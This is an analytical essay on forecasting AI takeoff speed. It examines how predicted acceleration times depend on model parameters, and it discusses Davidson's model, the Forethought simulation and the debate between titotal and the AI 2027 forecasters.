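Growth rates can rise for years without any feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total rose, as in the earlier example of human and AI output. If each company's growth rate stayed the same, combined growth would level off at tenfold a year.

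Feedback can also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *growth spurt* and expect AI to cause some, because it will help with some parts of developing a model more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, progress might speed up sharply at first, but the other half of the cost would remain, so training could never become more than twice as efficient. A spurt also ends if the part that AI improves reaches its own limit. For instance, a program that uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

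A temporary acceleration can look almost identical to a lasting one while it is happening. In both cases in the table, the pace of progress starts at 1 and rises by 25% in the first half-year. In one, it keeps rising by 25% every half-year, and in the other it levels off at three times its original value.

| Time since the start | Lasting acceleration | Levelling off at 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.25× | 1.25× |
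| 1 year | 1.56× | 1.52× |
| 18 months | 1.95× | 1.78× |
| 2 years | 2.44× | 2.03× |
| 4 years | 5.96× | 2.69× |

METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, contains the values of both cases for one year, 18 months and two years. Telling the cases apart by pace alone would therefore take more than two years, and by then a lasting acceleration would be well under way.

Burtsev notes that improvements can start to amplify one another before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can also be rapid without this. Measuring the strength of the feedback directly is therefore more useful than watching the pace of progress. A company could estimate with each new model how much an extra ECI point adds to its research, ideally by randomly giving some teams the new model and others the old one. If that figure kept rising from 9% towards 15%, the company would have some warning before the acceleration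 became obvious.

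## How much predicted takeoff times change with the assumptions

The estimate by Chan and colleagues that progress would become ten times faster about 17 months after full automation depends on three inputs: λ, β and the length of the first doubling. Changing them is easy, because the whole calculation fits into one formula. If d, the difference λ − β, is positive, each doubling of software takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, infinitely many doublings take T/(1 − 2^(−d)) in total, and growth is ten times as fast once 90% of that time has passed. The tenfold acceleration therefore takes

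0.9 · T / (1 − 2^(−d))

The result is proportional to T, so if the first doubling took nine months instead of 4.5, the 17 months would become 34. The effect of d is less uniform. The table keeps T at 4.5 months, and its last two columns assume that software can improve at most 100-fold.

| d | Growth ten times faster after | Software improvement needed for that | 100-fold limit reached after | Pace at the limit |
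|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | never | – | 58 months | 0.25× |
| 0 | never | – | 30 months | 1× |
| 0.1 | 60 months | 10 billion-fold | 25 months | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 31 months | 100,000-fold | 21 months | 2.5× |
| 0.39 | 17 months | 370-fold | 16 months | 6× |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 46-fold | 12 months | 16× |

Small differences in d matter most when d is near zero. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the predicted takeoff by 29 months, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 shortens it by only two. If d is zero or negative, the tenfold acceleration never happens.

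The disagreement is smaller than "never" suggests. If d is 0.05, growth becomes ten times faster after about ten years, and if d is −0.05, growth keeps slowing forever. But after 30 months, software would be about 170 times as good as at the start in the first case and 68 times as good in the second. Either improvement would be extraordinary, and people living through it might not notice which side of the threshold they were on.

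### One value of r, many durations

Most of the evidence concerns r, the ratio λ/β, which doesn't determine how long the acceleration takes. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.4 and the tenfold acceleration takes 31 months. If λ is 1.4 and β is 1.0, r is still 1.4, but the difference between λ and β doubles and the acceleration takes 17 months. If r is 1.4 and λ is 0.39, the value researchers measured for computer chess, the acceleration would take about four and a half years.

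Uncertainty about r widens the range of predicted times further. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for language models runs from 1.069 to 3.212. If λ is 1, a tenfold acceleration takes 11 months at the upper end of that interval and almost eight years at the lower end. If λ is 0.5, it takes 19 months to 15 years. So even someone who accepts this interval and is confident that progress will accelerate can't say whether a tenfold acceleration would take one year or ten.

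### How much room is left

To reach a tenfold speedup, a slow acceleration needs far more room for improvement than a fast one. With a 100-fold limit on improvement, progress at d = 0.1 never exceeds 1.6 times its starting pace, while at d = 0.6 it becomes ten times faster before reaching the limit. Anyone who predicts a gradual explosion from software alone therefore also predicts, perhaps unintentionally, that today's chips could run enormously better software than they do now.

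These figures are based on the assumption that the limit has no effect until software reaches it. In Forethought's simulation, r instead falls steadily as software approaches the limit. In the median case, progress stops accelerating once software is roughly 160 times as good as at the start, with most of the possible improvement still to come. Davidson and Houlden say this steady decline could be badly wrong in either direction. For example, r might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

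### Where the clock starts and stops

Two people can use the same equation and the same inputs and still report different durations if they choose different endpoints. With d at 0.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress is twice as fast after 9.5 months, ten times as fast after 17 months and 100 times as fast after 19 months. Changing the endpoint from tenfold to a hundredfold adds less than two months because progress is accelerating so quickly by then.

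Predicted takeoff times change less with d when takeoff is defined by the level of software than when it is defined by software's growth rate. As d falls from 0.6 to 0, the time until software is 100 times as good rises from 12 months to 30. The time until growth is ten times as fast is also 12 months when d is 0.6, but when d is 0, growth never becomes that fast. Uncertainty about d therefore matters less for forecasting when AI will reach a given ability than for forecasting when progress will become explosive.

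The time until progress is "ten times as fast" also depends on the pace it is compared with. Chan and colleagues assume that progress at full automation starts at today's pace. If it instead jumps to eight times that pace on the first day, as in Forethought's median case, and d is still 0.39, the first doubling takes about 17 days. Progress then takes about two months to become ten times as fast as on that first day, but only two weeks to become ten times as fast as today.

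The size of that jump depends on what counts as full automation, which is a matter of definition and doesn't affect how AI actually develops. Davidson and Houlden considered definitions ranging from a tenfold increase in research labour to a 100,000-fold one before choosing 900-fold. Under the tenfold definition, the explosion starts early and looks slow, though rising computing power, which their simulation leaves out, would speed it up. Under the 100,000-fold definition, much of the explosion has already happened before measurement begins.

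At the other end, *AI 2027* gave a median forecast of eight months from the superhuman coder to the superintelligent AI researcher, which Davidson and Houlden very roughly equate with six years of AI progress at the recent pace. It forecast that AI would take five more months, equivalent to perhaps another four years of progress at that pace, to become superintelligent in every cognitive field. The takeoff therefore lasts eight or 13 months, depending on which milestone counts as superintelligence. Either way, progress averages about nine times its recent pace.

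### What moves Davidson's three years

In Davidson's 2023 model, takeoff time is the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. The effective FLOP gap between the two affects this time more than any other single input. The table shows how large the effect is, assuming no help from AI. It divides the gap by two growth rates of effective compute, the 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's simplest extrapolation and the 13-fold a year implied by Kwa's more recent figures.

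| Effective FLOP gap | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 5 years | 1.8 years |
| 10,000 (Davidson's best guess) | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| 100 million | 20 years | 7.2 years |

All four gaps fall within the range Davidson considered plausible. The duration varies by a factor of eight across these gaps and by a factor of 2.8 between the two growth rates. AI's contribution to research shortens every duration, and it takes more years off the long ones because the feedback operates for longer.

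The table doesn't include the amount of computing needed to train AGI, which mainly affects the date of takeoff. If the gap stays the same, a lower requirement brings forward the start and the end of takeoff together. It can still affect the duration indirectly, because investment and research may be growing faster or slower when takeoff begins. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* claims that some of Davidson's inputs were far off and that correcting them moves his model's median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. That ten-year shift needn't mean a similar change in the length of takeoff.

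The returns to software research affect the duration more directly. Davidson used 1.25, half of what his reading of the data suggested. With λ at 1, returns of 1.25 correspond to a d of 0.2 in the simple equation, and returns of 2.5 to a d of 0.6. Using 2.5 would cut the time to a tenfold acceleration from 31 months to 12, assuming the same 4.5-month first doubling. Takeoff in Davidson's full model depends on many other factors, so it wouldn't shrink in exactly that proportion.

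When Epoch AI put an interactive version of the model online, Kokotajlo changed all three inputs at once. He lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 3 × 10²⁹, reduced the gap from 10,000 to 100 and doubled the software returns to 2.5. He reduced the gap because Davidson's report says that a smaller training requirement probably goes with a smaller gap. The lower requirement and smaller gap together put the 20% level at 3 × 10²⁷ operations, about 33,000 times lower than Davidson's.

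With these settings, AI could do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and growth became infinite around mid-2028. This matched a story about the coming years that Kokotajlo had written almost two years earlier, which shows that the model can be made to fit his view but not that his view is right. The 32% is close to the 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026, but Anthropic measured a share of its research work rather than a share of tasks.

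### Inputs that multiply one another

Davidson and Houlden's equations show how each input affects their simulation, though they don't formally rank the inputs. The initial speed-up, which ranges from 2 to 32, has the simplest effect. Doubling it makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its maximum pace.

The effects of the other inputs depend on one another. The next table compares the peak pace of progress with the pace just after full automation, calculated with the model's equations. It varies r and the room for improvement, which is measured in years of AI progress at the recent pace, and keeps every other input at its median.

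| r at the start | 6 years of room | 11 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 1.2 | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 3.6 | 7× | 31× | 140× |

In the middle row, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump, and the room for improvement hardly affects the peak. In the bottom row, the room for improvement changes the peak by a factor of 20. It is the least certain input in the simulation, and it strongly affects the chance of an extreme explosion but matters very little in the typical case.

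Davidson and Houlden also vary p, which measures how strongly the pace responds to extra AI labour, from 0.15 to 0.6, but call it "less important". They are right about the median case, where the peak ranges only from 1.1 to 1.4 times the starting pace. But with r at 3.6 and 11 years of room, the peak would range from about 6 to 950 times the starting pace. Sensitivity analyses often change one input at a time and keep the rest at their medians, which would not show this wider range.

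A single judgement within an input can also have a large effect. Davidson and Houlden's last correction to r, which accounts for software becoming harder to improve before full automation, lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2. This reduces the median peak pace from 2.6 to 1.2 times the starting pace. A researcher who accepted every correction but this one could easily reach a different conclusion about whether software progress takes off.

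### The slope of research taste

In the AI Futures Model, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The forecasters measure this taste by comparison with human researchers. They assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, chooses experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the value of the chosen experiments by about 1.5.

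If AI's research taste rises by two standard deviations with every tenfold increase in effective compute, it doubles 0.37 times for each doubling of effective compute. If it rises by four standard deviations, it doubles 0.73 times. Better taste can sustain acceleration by itself only if this figure is larger than β. With an illustrative β of 0.5, progress would slow down in the first case and accelerate in the second. The slope is hard to estimate because nobody has observed AI's research taste move through the whole human range or beyond it. On the same scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable, but no human example can confirm that such valuable ideas exist.

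Several other inputs could make the period from Automated Coder to superintelligence longer than six and a half years. They include the Automated Coder's initial research taste, the effect of having less computing power for experiments, and how far AI must surpass top researchers before it can match top experts in other fields. Another is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, which has a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

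With Lifland's inputs, the median simulation takes about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median is two years and Kokotajlo's is a year and a half, because both adjust for things the model omits. These adjustments shorten the forecast by a factor of 2.5 or more, so the reasons for them are as important as the model for understanding why the two expect a fast takeoff.

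### When the equation itself is in doubt

Varying a simulation's inputs doesn't show how the results would change if its equation were wrong. Forethought's simulation, for example, always sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, at exactly 1, so none of its runs can include the hard ceiling on research speed that a lower σ would impose. Davidson and Houlden also leave out radical new approaches to AI and the possibility that the current approach stops working, and say they probably underestimate the chance of extreme results in both directions.

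A different equation can fit the same early data and give a very different date. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 1.31. If each doubling instead added a fixed amount to the growth rate, equal to 36% of its starting value, the first two doublings would still take 4.5 and 3.4 months, and the third would take 2.8 months instead of 2.6. After ten months, only very precise measurements could distinguish the two equations. But the tenfold acceleration comes after 17 months under the first equation and 34 under the second, and under the second, software never reaches infinity.

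A dispute of this kind followed the publication of *AI 2027*. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized the model behind its forecast for the superhuman coder. The forecast concerns when takeoff starts rather than how long it lasts, but the problem is the same. In one version of the model, the time horizon of AI systems started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the last. Those doubling times add up to 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

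As a result, the starting point has surprisingly little influence. Going from a 15-minute horizon to one of 250 hours, or about six working weeks, takes ten doublings, which this curve completes in 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would require another 36 doublings but add only 15 months, compared with more than 13 years under steady exponential growth. One reader tried the nanosecond start in the published simulation, which mixes several curves. The most common date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

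titotal also objected that the forecasters had fixed the 10% figure without allowing for uncertainty, and that METR's record contained only 11 data points. To show how little these could settle, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters' reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepts some of this criticism. titotal had found a programming error in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research. Because of the error, the model implied that AI had already made progress about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters put the gain at 3–30%. Correcting it moved the median date by nine months. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections prompted by titotal and another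 critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters agree that many curves fit the data, but they still defend an accelerating one. They had given it a weight of 45% and now think that was too low. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. They also point out that long tasks draw on many of the same skills, so an AI that can manage a 1,000-year project probably needs to learn less to manage a 2,000-year one than it did to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones.

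These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but not at any particular time. The bend could begin at a horizon of a day or of a century, and neither argument supports the specific figure of 10% per doubling. Titotal has the stronger case here, because the forecast for the next few years depends on when the bend begins and how sharp it is. A different choice of curve could move the predicted date by years, whereas fixing the programming error moved it by months.

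titotal concluded that people shouldn't base major decisions on such models and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters reply that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and that ignoring AGI when deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, amounts to assuming that it is far away. They also favour plans that work under extreme uncertainty, provided that these include the possibility that AGI comes soon.
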